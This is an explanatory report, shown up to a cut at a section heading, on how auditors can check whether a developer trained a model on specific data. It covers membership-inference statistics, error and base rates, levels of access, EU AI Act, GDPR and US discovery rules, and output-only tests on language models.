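# Verifying that a model was trained on specific data: methods, access and disclosure

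## What a training-data audit sets out to show

In a training-data audit, an auditor checks a claim about which data a developer used to train a machine-learning model. Audits are needed because a finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell which photographs or texts shaped those numbers just by reading them.

The photographer Greg Peverill-Conti ran into a version of the problem in 2019. That January, IBM released a collection of nearly a million Flickr photos with notes on each subject's appearance. *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reported that the collection was meant to help train face recognition. More than 700 of the pictures were Peverill-Conti's. They carried Creative Commons licences, but the people in them did not know about this use, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train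 image recognition tech without user consent*. Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets* reported that IBM published no list of its sources, so NBC News built a search tool.

A photographer can use a list or a search tool to check whether a portrait is in the collection, but this does not show whether a particular company's face recognition model trained on the portrait. The company may have used all or part of the collection, or taken the same picture directly from Flickr. This question now arises in lawsuits. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over Facebook and Instagram users' facial data, arguing in part that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos.

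### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness

The photographer's question is about inclusion, meaning whether the developer used a particular record. Rights holders mostly make inclusion claims. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. A practical advantage of an inclusion claim is that the claimant can give the auditor the record. Strong proof that the developer used one record may also be enough.

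An exclusion claim is a claim that the developer did not train on particular data. Maintainers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, need evidence of exclusion because a model trained on the test questions can score well by recall. A regulator needs it after telling a developer to leave out someone's data, and a buyer needs it when a supplier promises that no unlicensed pictures were used. Exclusion is harder to support from a model's behaviour than inclusion, because a model can train on a record and show no detectable sign of it.

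A completeness claim is that the developer declared all the training data it used. Regulators and buyers need it whenever they rely on a developer's list of sources. It amounts to an exclusion claim about everything not on the list, which no auditor can test record by record. An auditor can refute it by proving that the developer used a single undeclared record, but no number of clean checks can prove it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem, separate from the integrity of evaluation data, which is the benchmark maintainer's concern.

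Before testing any of these claims, the auditor has to decide what counts as a record. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, distinguish tests for whether a developer used a specific image from tests for whether it used any image of a given person. A photographer who owns the rights to one portrait needs to know whether that image was used, while the sitter may care only whether any image of them was. A test can show that images of the sitter were used without showing that the portrait was. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) argues that existing tests identify groups of similar records that a model has memorized, not the exact records. If so, a positive result for the portrait could come from other photographs of the same face. That possibility would not matter to the sitter, but it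 would be a serious weakness in the photographer's case.

### Why a model carries traces of its data

To train a model, the developer feeds records into it, computes a loss that measures how wrong each output is, changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. For a model that sorts pictures into classes, the usual loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

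A member is a record that the developer used in training, and any other record is a non-member. Training lowers the loss on members directly, but it lowers the loss on non-members only as far as patterns from the members carry over to them. Members therefore tend to have lower loss, and this difference is the simplest trace of training data. Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a record is a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes early methods as setting a single threshold and classifying every record with a loss below it as a member.

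The size of the difference depends on overfitting. A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new records of the same kind, and the difference between its accuracy on the two is called the generalization gap. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) measured how well membership inference worked on image classifiers with very different gaps. They tested under favorable conditions, with full access to the model and the true membership status of up to 80% of the records. In the selection of results below, guessing would achieve 50%. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

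| Data and model (Rezaei and Liu) | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Gap, in points | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.7% | 99.1% | 0.7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 87.9% | 80.0% | 7.9 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100.0% | 82.8% | 17.2 | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% | 43.9% | 48.6 | 74.0% |

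The relation is loose (the ImageNet model has a wider gap than the CIFAR-10 one but leaks less membership information), but its direction is clear enough. Rezaei and Liu also tried a crude rule that calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, this rule reached 72.0% and beat the trained test. Much of what such tests detect may simply be that models make more mistakes on new pictures. Among correctly classified pictures, members and non-members looked nearly alike.

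A model can memorize some records without overfitting much on average. If one training portrait resembles no other in the set, the other records don't help the model get it right, so the weights have to hold something specific to that portrait. Öztürk and Marcel cite a theoretical result by Feldman that when data contain many such rare cases, a model must memorize some of them to generalize as well as possible. An unusual record can therefore leave a clear trace in a model even when ordinary records leave almost none, and an average over all records will hide this.

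For face recognition, the photographer's case, the best evidence on what weakens the trace comes from Öztürk and Marcel's own experiment. A deployed face recognition model outputs an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, for each face, but no class or loss. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photos together. If each person's photos cluster more tightly for people in the training set than for strangers, that difference is a trace. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 models and measured the trace with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 means no information. They drew both groups from the same photo collection. For one typical design, the AUC of the best single measure fell from 1.00 with 1,000 people in the training set to 0.65 with 100,000, while recognition improved. Longer training strengthened the trace, though much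 less in models trained on many people.

So the trace of the training data fades but doesn't vanish, at least at this scale. A model that has to work on people outside its training data performs better if it handles them the same way as the people it was trained on, which makes the two groups hard for an auditor to tell apart. DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Active Membership Inference Test (aMINT)*, describe generalizing well and distinguishing training data from other data as fundamentally opposed aims. A good commercial model with a very large training set is likely to be hard to audit.

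### The null hypothesis and two error rates

Since the trace is a matter of degree, any test that turns it into a yes or no will make mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, and if the test labels everything as a member, both are 100%.

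Statisticians put the accusation in the form of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not train the model on the record, and the auditor tries to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if that were so. Zhang and colleagues make this exact with an imagined coin. The developer has collected a dataset that contains the record *x*. It flips the coin, removes *x* or leaves it in accordingly, and trains the model *f*. The auditor computes some number *T*(*f*, *x*), such as the loss on *x*, and rejects the null hypothesis if the number falls in a region *S* fixed beforehand. Then

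false positive rate = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*, given training without *x*]

true positive rate = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*, given training with *x*].

These probabilities are calculated for one fixed record over repeated training runs, whereas the share of test records wrongly flagged as training data is calculated over many records for one model. The two can differ, and an auditor needs the first to answer a developer who says that this model just happens to do well on this portrait. Outside the laboratory, an auditor usually cannot retrain the model without *x*, so Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can bound the false positive rate for a production model this way.

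Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the developer left the record out of the training data. For an exclusion claim, the error rate that matters is the false negative rate, the share of training records that the test misses, which equals one minus the true positive rate. A test tuned for accusations, with very few false positives, will often miss many training records and be nearly useless for showing exclusion.

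### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged record is a member depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the proportion of tested records that are members.

A verifier is a second model trained to predict whether a record is a member. The share of its flags that are correct depends on what proportion of the tested records are members. DeAlcala and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.86 for a verifier trained together with a small face recognition model, so 86% is a realistic figure for an example. If a verifier is right on 86% of members and 86% of non-members, and 100 of 10,000 records are members, it flags 86 members and 1,386 non-members, so about 6% of its flags are correct. If half of the 10,000 records are members, it flags 4,300 members and 700 non-members, so 86% of its flags are correct.

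| | 100 members in 10,000 | 5,000 members in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 86 | 4,300 |
| Non-members flagged | 1,386 | 700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 5.8% | 86% |
| Members among the unflagged records | 14 of 8,528 (0.2%) | 700 of 5,000 (14%) |

The verifier is the same in both columns, and so is its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members. Balanced accuracy alone therefore does not tell an auditor what a flag is worth. Writing *b* for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the two error rates,

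share of flags that are correct = TPR × *b* / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

When members are rare, false positives outnumber true positives unless the false positive rate is very low. With 100 members in 10,000, lowering that rate from 14% to 0.1% would mean the verifier still flagged 86 members but only about 10 non-members, so about nine in ten flags would be right.

Rezaei and Liu ran the same membership test on a CIFAR-100 model several times, changing only the ratio of members (records used in training) to non-members. The test's flags were correct 87% of the time with five members to each non-member, 58% with equal numbers, and 21% with one member to five non-members. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 61% and 62% throughout. The five-to-one ratio comes from CIFAR's split between training and test images, and at that ratio, flagging every record would be correct 83% of the time.

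Setting the base rate in a real audit is a matter of judgement. Rezaei and Liu point out that any training set contains only a tiny fraction of all photographs, and they see no practical way to estimate the true ratio. But a photographer brings a specific portrait. If the developer is known to have collected widely from Flickr, and the portrait was public there at the time, the starting probability may be well above 1%. An auditor should state the figure and the reason for it, because the other side will dispute it.

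Testing many records together also helps. Suppose Peverill-Conti submitted 700 pictures to the verifier above. It would flag about 98 of them if the developer had used none and about 602 if it had used them all. These counts are far apart, even though any single flag is weak evidence. They depend on the 14% error rate holding for this photographer's pictures, which it may not. *RepoMark* (2025), a paper on auditing models of computer code, warns more generally that error rates set under experimental conditions are not guaranteed to hold in a real audit, where nobody has the true labels.

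### Strength of evidence, access and developer burden

The first of three criteria for comparing audit methods is the strength of the evidence, which includes error rates and base rates. It covers how low the false positive rate is and how well anyone can know it, which of the three claims the result bears on, and whether a dishonest developer could have manipulated the result.

The second criterion is the access a method needs. Some methods need only the model's outputs. Others need activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input), the weights, part of the training data, or the records of the training run. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference* (2024) uses access to distinguish audits from attacks: an auditor, unlike an attacker, can expect to have the original model. Whether an auditor can insist on this access is partly a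 legal matter, and differs between, for example, a regulator and a photographer.

The third criterion is the burden on the developer, which includes computing time, staff time, any loss in the model's accuracy, and the exposure of trade secrets or other people's personal data. Giving the auditor less access can mean more burden. When an auditor trains a verifier on a finished model, the developer has to open the model to the auditor and hand over some of the training data. DeAlcala and colleagues propose that the developer train the verifier alongside the model instead. This can keep the model and data private, but it adds work during training and usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

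## What access an auditor can obtain

An auditor can run a test only if the developer, or someone with power over the developer, provides the access the test needs. That access ranges from text that anyone can get from a chatbot to the complete records of a training run. Broader access usually requires the developer to disclose more.

### The access ladder

| Level of access | What the auditor learns | What the developer exposes |
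|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | What the model writes in reply to chosen inputs, including any passage it reproduces word for word | Nothing beyond ordinary use |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model expected each word of a record | Detailed outputs that help a competitor imitate the model |
| Activations | How the model processes a record internally | Part of the model's design |
| Weights and gradients | All of the above, on the auditor's own machines, and how each record would change the weights | The product itself, since anyone with the weights can run it |
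| Labelled sample of training data | Some known members, for setting up a test | Those records, with any personal or licensed material in them |
| Full training data | Whether a record is in the files | Sources, selection methods and possible legal liability |
| Checkpoints and code | How the weights developed during training | The training recipe |
| Commitments only | Nothing at first, but later whether data or weights have changed | Almost nothing |

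A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and from these the auditor can compute the loss on a passage of *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token, given the tokens before it).

If the three tokens of a passage have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 4.6)/3, or 1.8. To calculate this, the auditor needs the probabilities for text they supply, so a service that returns probabilities only for text the model generates is not sufficient.

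Activations are easier to share than weights. *Is My Data in Your AI?* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2025) points out that an auditor can work with activations without having all the weights. The developer can run the records through the model and send the activations, but the auditor must trust that they came from the audited model. With the weights, the auditor can also compute gradients, which show how far and in which direction a record would push each weight during training. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute both activations and gradients without asking.

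Access to the training data is separate from access to the model. A labelled sample consists of records that the developer identifies as members of the training set, but the developer chooses them and may do so to influence the result. An auditor with the full dataset can search it for the record in question, though the developer could have removed that record beforehand. Letting outsiders examine a whole dataset without exposing its contents would be a useful compromise, but Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem.

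A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds the developer to specific data or weights without revealing them. If the developer published a commitment to the data before the dispute began, the auditor can check whether the data still matches it.

### Public summaries in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, and the level of detail required depends on where the data came from.

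| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and of what type (text, image, video, audio) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
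| Users of the developer's services | Whether there are any such data, and from which services |
| Outputs of other AI models | Names of the general-purpose models on the market, and information about any others |

The thresholds leave a lot out. A developer that scraped a million domains has to list 100,000 of them, and a small company only 1,000. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type the developer used. If the public text datasets came to 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 300 billion, so a collection of two million novels, at roughly 130,000 tokens each, could go unnamed. Developers also have to report total size only in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for text.

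The form does not identify individual books or photographs, because the Commission thought that naming them would go beyond a summary. If the summary names a public dataset, however, a photographer can download it and look for the portrait. As with IBM's Flickr collection, a match makes inclusion likely but does not prove it. A listed domain is weaker evidence, but it supports a higher base rate for pictures that were on that site. For unlisted domains, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular site.

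The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says the Office will check whether the developer filled in the form correctly, not whether it used a specific work. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot fill them.

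California's training-data transparency law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers released in 2022 or later and offer to Californians. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training datasets on its website, including their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it first used them. For licensed data, the requirement to disclose sources or owners goes further than the EU form. But the law doesn't require a list of domains, gives auditors no access and sets no penalty of its own, and a developer can comply without identifying any individual record.

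Neither summary would help Peverill-Conti much. A model that only recognises faces is not general-purpose and does not generate content, so it most likely falls outside both laws.

### What EU authorities can demand

The Commission can obtain more information about a general-purpose model than the public summary contains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidation of the amended Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If this is not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or other technical means, including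 source code.

Neither article names weights, activations or training data. The wording is probably broad enough to cover them, but the Commission can obtain them only if it needs them to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. Other laws determine whether a developer infringed a novelist's copyright. The Commission could therefore in principle obtain a single record, but it is unlikely to seek one on a rights holder's behalf.

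National authorities have a more explicit power over the data of high-risk systems. These are systems that serve as safety components in certain regulated products, or that are used for a purpose the Act lists, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification. Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the training, validation and testing data as far as their task requires it. An authority with this access can check whether the data include a particular photograph. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted the checks it can do with data and documents, or found them insufficient.

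Article 78 limits what the authority can disclose, because it must protect trade secrets. The authority must also request only the data it strictly needs and delete them afterwards. Anyone may complain to the authority under Article 85, and it must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to learn whether the photograph was in the data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation does not settle the matter, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

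These powers have little practical use for now, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties that come with them. The rules and duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline.

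If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a face recognition system to shops in November 2027, and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards, could therefore avoid giving access to its training photographs under Article 74.

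The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office has the same powers over data and source code as a national authority. A company may decline a simple request from the Office but not a formal decision, which the Office can enforce with daily penalties. The Office can also inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to keep data and documents. A retention order could matter a great deal in an audit, because a developer may otherwise delete the training data before anyone asks for them.

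### What the EU database holds

Some researchers have assumed that auditors will have much easier access than this. In the Membership Inference Test (MINT), an auditor trains a verifier on a model's outputs or activations. DeAlcala and colleagues, who invented MINT, justify this access partly by law, writing that EU regulation requires developers to register trained models in an EU database. They repeated the claim in a later paper on training the verifier and the model together, and added that registration allows external audits.

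Article 71 of the EU AI Act sets up a database of information about AI systems. It covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, and systems with a listed use that their developers have assessed as not high-risk. The entries are written descriptions that include details such as who is responsible for the system and what it is for. Most are public, but those for law enforcement and migration systems are in a restricted section. The article does not require anyone to deposit weights or training data, or to provide a way of querying the model, and it does not cover general-purpose models as such. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have since shortened the entries for systems that developers assess as not high-risk.

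The first MINT paper relied on the position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, a year before the final Act, which may explain some of the confusion. Its broader premise, that authorities can require developers to cooperate, is more accurate. But that power comes from the articles on supervision, not from registration. An authority has to use it case by case, and a private auditor does not have it. Article 74(12) clearly covers the training records that a verifier needs, but an authority would have to get the activations that MINT uses under a more general power, such as the one in the EU's market surveillance regulation to acquire a product and reverse-engineer it.

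### Requests for personal data

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation whether it is processing personal data about them and, if so, get a copy and any available information about its source. The organisation normally has one month to reply and can extend this by two more. In principle, this is the only way a private person can ask about a single record without going to court. Because the right belongs to the person the data is about, the sitter in a portrait can use it but the photographer who owns the copyright cannot.

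A developer with billions of unlabelled pictures can argue that it cannot tell which ones show the person asking. Article 11 of the GDPR then relieves it of most of its duty to provide access unless the person supplies information that makes them identifiable. Sending the exact portrait, or the address of the page where it appeared, may help. If the developer has deleted the training data, there may be no copy left to provide. Whether the weights themselves contain personal data is disputed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that this depends on the model. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right to see their data but excludes much publicly available information, which may rule out a photograph that the person posted openly.

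Data protection authorities can obtain more access than individuals can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand access to all the personal data and information they need for their tasks, as well as to premises and equipment. This power is fully in force, unlike the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

### Court-ordered inspection

In a US copyright case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other during discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a party to inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's electronic data if the request is relevant and proportionate. Discovery can provide access at any level of the ladder, including the full data. In 2024, in a class action by the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors, OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs' side inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. Under terms like these, only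 lawyers and experts bound by confidentiality typically see the data, which is withheld from the public and often from the claimants themselves.

Inspection can reveal a single work, but a match may not prove that a model was trained on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the parties agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, authors could look up their books on a list of roughly 480,000 works that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic had trained its models on selections from its collection, so a listed book was not necessarily in any particular model's training data.

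The main difficulty is reaching discovery. Meta's argument in the Illinois case, that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos, is aimed at this stage. Similarly, under Article 6 of the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a court can order the opposing party to present evidence once the claimant has produced reasonably available evidence for the claim. A claimant therefore needs some evidence of use to obtain better evidence, and a test on the model's outputs may be enough for this even if it is too weak to win the case.

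### Contracts

A customer can obtain by contract whatever the developer will agree to. Whatever the contract says, Article 53 of the AI Act entitles companies that build their own systems on a general-purpose model to documentation of the training data's type, origin and curation. Many open-source models are exempt from this rule. When a company uses another firm's component in a high-risk system, Article 25 will also require a written agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Neither article requires anyone to identify individual records.

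A useful contract names the model version, states which data the developer did or did not use rather than only promising that it respected copyright, and lets an independent auditor test that statement. It should also require the developer to keep training records for a fixed period and to obtain matching rights from its data suppliers. Otherwise the developer may have no records to show the auditor for the data it bought. A promise backed by compensation has value even without inspection, because it shifts the loss from a false statement to the developer, but it does not reveal whether the statement is true.

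### A novelist, an authority and a customer

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose language model and keeps the weights private. A novelist believes the developer trained it on her novel. A company has used the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and it wants to be sure the developer used no pirated books. A national market surveillance authority wants to know whether the declaration of the tool's training data is complete.

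The novelist starts with the model's text outputs, and with token probabilities if the service returns them for text she supplies. The public summaries may name a dataset that she can search. If her publisher licensed the novel, the EU form will show only that the developer licensed some text. A personal data request covers information about her, such as a biography, but is unlikely to cover the novel itself. She has to sue to get more access. If her case reaches discovery, her experts may be able to search the full training data, and her lawyers can ask for checkpoints and code.

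The authority will be able to demand the ranking tool's own training data from the company once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. That data may be only a small set of records the company used to adapt the underlying model, whose developer holds the rest. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75(3). The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant, which need not include the full training data. If the developer had built the ranking tool itself, the AI Office would normally handle the whole case.

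The company gets documentation under Article 53, and any further access depends on its bargaining power. A small customer on standard terms will probably get only the model's text outputs. A large one might obtain activations or a labelled sample for its auditor, though the developer will be reluctant to share weights, and data protection law limits which personal records the developer may share. If the company signs before the developer trains the next version, it can also ask for commitments, checkpoints and logs from the first day of the run. The novelist and the authority usually seek access after training has finished, when they can obtain only the records the developer happened to keep.

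## Testing a finished model from its outputs

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book can begin testing without the developer's help, because she has the text and can query the model. An auditor first chooses a test statistic, a number computed from the model's outputs that tends to differ between texts in the training data (members) and other texts (non-members). The auditor then computes it for passages of the novel and for comparable texts that the developer cannot have used, such as texts written after training ended. If the novel's score is more extreme than nearly all the scores of these known non-members, the auditor reports the novel as a member. If 1% of the known non-members have scores at least as extreme as the novel's, the auditor would estimate a false positive rate of about 1%.

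The scores are easy to compute, but finding non-members that make a fair comparison is hard. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether an outsider can find any.

### Loss thresholds, likelihood ratios and shadow models

The simplest test flags a record as training data if its loss is below a single threshold. For text, papers often report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.8 is a perplexity of about 6. The test can wrongly flag text that is easy to predict. Any good language model has a low loss on a standard copyright notice, whether or not the developer trained on that particular copy.

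*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual corrections. One divides the model's score by the compressed size of the text, since repetitive text compresses well. Another compares the loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text. A third, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, because a model gives predictable tokens high probabilities even if it did not train on the text. For a passage of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, a Min-K% score over the lowest third uses only the 0.01.

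These corrections still apply one threshold to every record. A likelihood ratio instead compares two predictions about the same record:

Λ(*x*) = *p*(*s*, given training with *x*) / *p*(*s*, given training without *x*).

Here *s* is the audited model's score on *x*, and *p* is the probability density of that score. A ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as likely if the developer used *x* as it is otherwise. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the two densities for a classifier. The auditor trains many reference models, some with *x* and some without, and computes the log-odds, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), for each one, where *q* is the probability the model gives to the right class. The log-odds in each group roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and a standard deviation are enough to describe them.

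Suppose the log-odds for a portrait average 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 4 in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 1. (Log-odds of 2 and 4 are probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98.) If the audited model's log-odds are 4, the ratio is about 3.6, which is modest evidence of membership. If both curves are right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on *s* finds more members at the same false positive rate.

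Reference models of this kind go back to the shadow models that Reza Shokri and three colleagues introduced in 2017. The auditor trains several shadow models on similar data to imitate the audited model. Because the auditor chose the data, they know which examples are members of each shadow model's training set, and can train a classifier to distinguish outputs for members from outputs for non-members. They then apply the classifier to the audited model's outputs.

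This is feasible for a small image classifier if the auditor knows the design and training method well enough to copy them. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approach does not scale to large language models, which have too many parameters and need too much computation. An outsider auditing a commercial language model usually has only the finished model.

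### A test that needs only text

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for the many services that do not return token probabilities. The auditor gives the model the first half of a passage and samples 50 or 100 continuations. For each one, the auditor computes the coverage, which is the share of tokens in the real second half that lie in runs of at least *L* tokens also found in the continuation. If the real second half has 100 tokens and the continuation contains matching runs of 12 and 8 tokens, the coverage with *L* = 5 is 20%. The auditor can then take the highest coverage across all the continuations, since a model is unlikely to closely reproduce a passage it was not trained on even once.

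The test takes little compute. Each prompt and its continuation are together about as long as the passage, so generating 50 continuations for every passage of a 130,000-token novel takes about 6.5 million tokens. More continuations improved the results.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the comparison texts. Hallinan and colleagues assumed that developers had collected Wikipedia text from before 2017, so they treated it as members and text from after the models' cutoff dates as non-members. One benchmark used old and new texts from different articles, and the other used old and new versions of the same articles. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

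| Audited model (Hallinan and colleagues) | Different articles | Versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the apparent success on GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared when the topics matched. The second benchmark may be too hard, because two versions of an article share some text, and a model that memorized the shared text will score high on both versions. Still, a score of 0.55 is little better than guessing. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models are harder to test, but this is true only for the matched articles. With different articles, the newer models look easier to test than GPT-3.5.

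Their results on books are more relevant to the novelist. Coverage reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 on three versions of GPT-3.5, but the members were famous books and the non-members were books published after 2023, so the comparison has the same weakness.

A model can also produce a close match without having trained on the text. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further) on a public set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. They counted how often its replies nearly copied the answers in the set. In the four main categories, the fine-tuned model did so for 1,490 of 9,157 instructions, and the original model, which had not trained on the set, did so for 620. Many questions have one natural answer, so an auditor who counted near-copies without a baseline could accuse an innocent developer.

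They propose that the auditor build the baseline by collecting models that did not train on the dataset and fine-tuning a copy of each on it. The auditor then checks whether the audited model's replies are more like those of the original models or the fine-tuned copies. In their experiments, this identified nearly every model correctly, except when the developer had used less than half of the dataset. The method suits fine-tuning data because it is practical for an auditor to fine-tune a few small models, but not to train a large one from scratch.

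### Why an outsider cannot bound the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that none of these tests can prove that a developer trained a production model on a given text. Because the false positive rate is a probability over training runs, an auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the text to measure it directly. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and even someone who knew both would have to pay for the runs. An auditor who simply counts false positives would need about 300 retrained models with none to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. A developer could do this for a small classifier, but nobody will do it for a large language model.

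Auditors therefore estimate the false positive rate from the share of known non-members that the test flags on the one finished model. Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary "bad" model to show how far this estimate can be from the true rate. Suppose that when a developer trains without *x*, the loss on *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the loss on every other non-member is always 1. An auditor who flags any loss below 0.5 will flag none of the other non-members and estimate a false positive rate of 0%, but the true rate for *x* is 50%. Testing more non-members would not help, because their losses don't show how the loss on *x* varies between training runs.

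Real losses probably don't often vary as much as in this example. This variation would also matter less if the auditor had picked *x* at random from the comparison texts, because a random pick would rarely be such an odd record. The marking methods in the next section rely on random choice. But the novelist is testing her novel because she wrote it, and she may have chosen it over her other books because the model seems to know it well.

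The second part of the argument is that the known non-members are usually newer than the text in question, and a model can handle old and new texts differently without having trained on either. Maini and colleagues showed this on a standard benchmark that uses older Wikipedia articles as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. They replaced the older articles with others that the developer had held out of training, so that neither group contained a member. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7. When they compared Wikipedia articles from the training data with held-out articles of the same kind, the AUC fell close to 0.5, which is chance level, so the benchmark had been measuring the age of the articles.

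Some researchers have tried to remove the age difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. One group compared scientific papers from the months before and after OpenLLaMA's February 2023 cutoff. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart, as a fair comparison requires. However, the cutoff date shows only when the developer collected the latest data. If the developer had copied the archive of papers a year earlier, none of the supposed members would be in the training set. The stated date may also be wrong, because developers sometimes update a model without changing the date. And this approach cannot help with a novel from 2015, because comparable non-members from that year may not exist.

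The argument rules out these tests as proof, but a high score can still be a reason to investigate. It can raise the probability that the developer used the novel, and may help the novelist's case reach discovery. An auditor who reports such a score should describe the non-members and not present the share of them that the test flagged as the chance of a false accusation.

### Testing a whole collection

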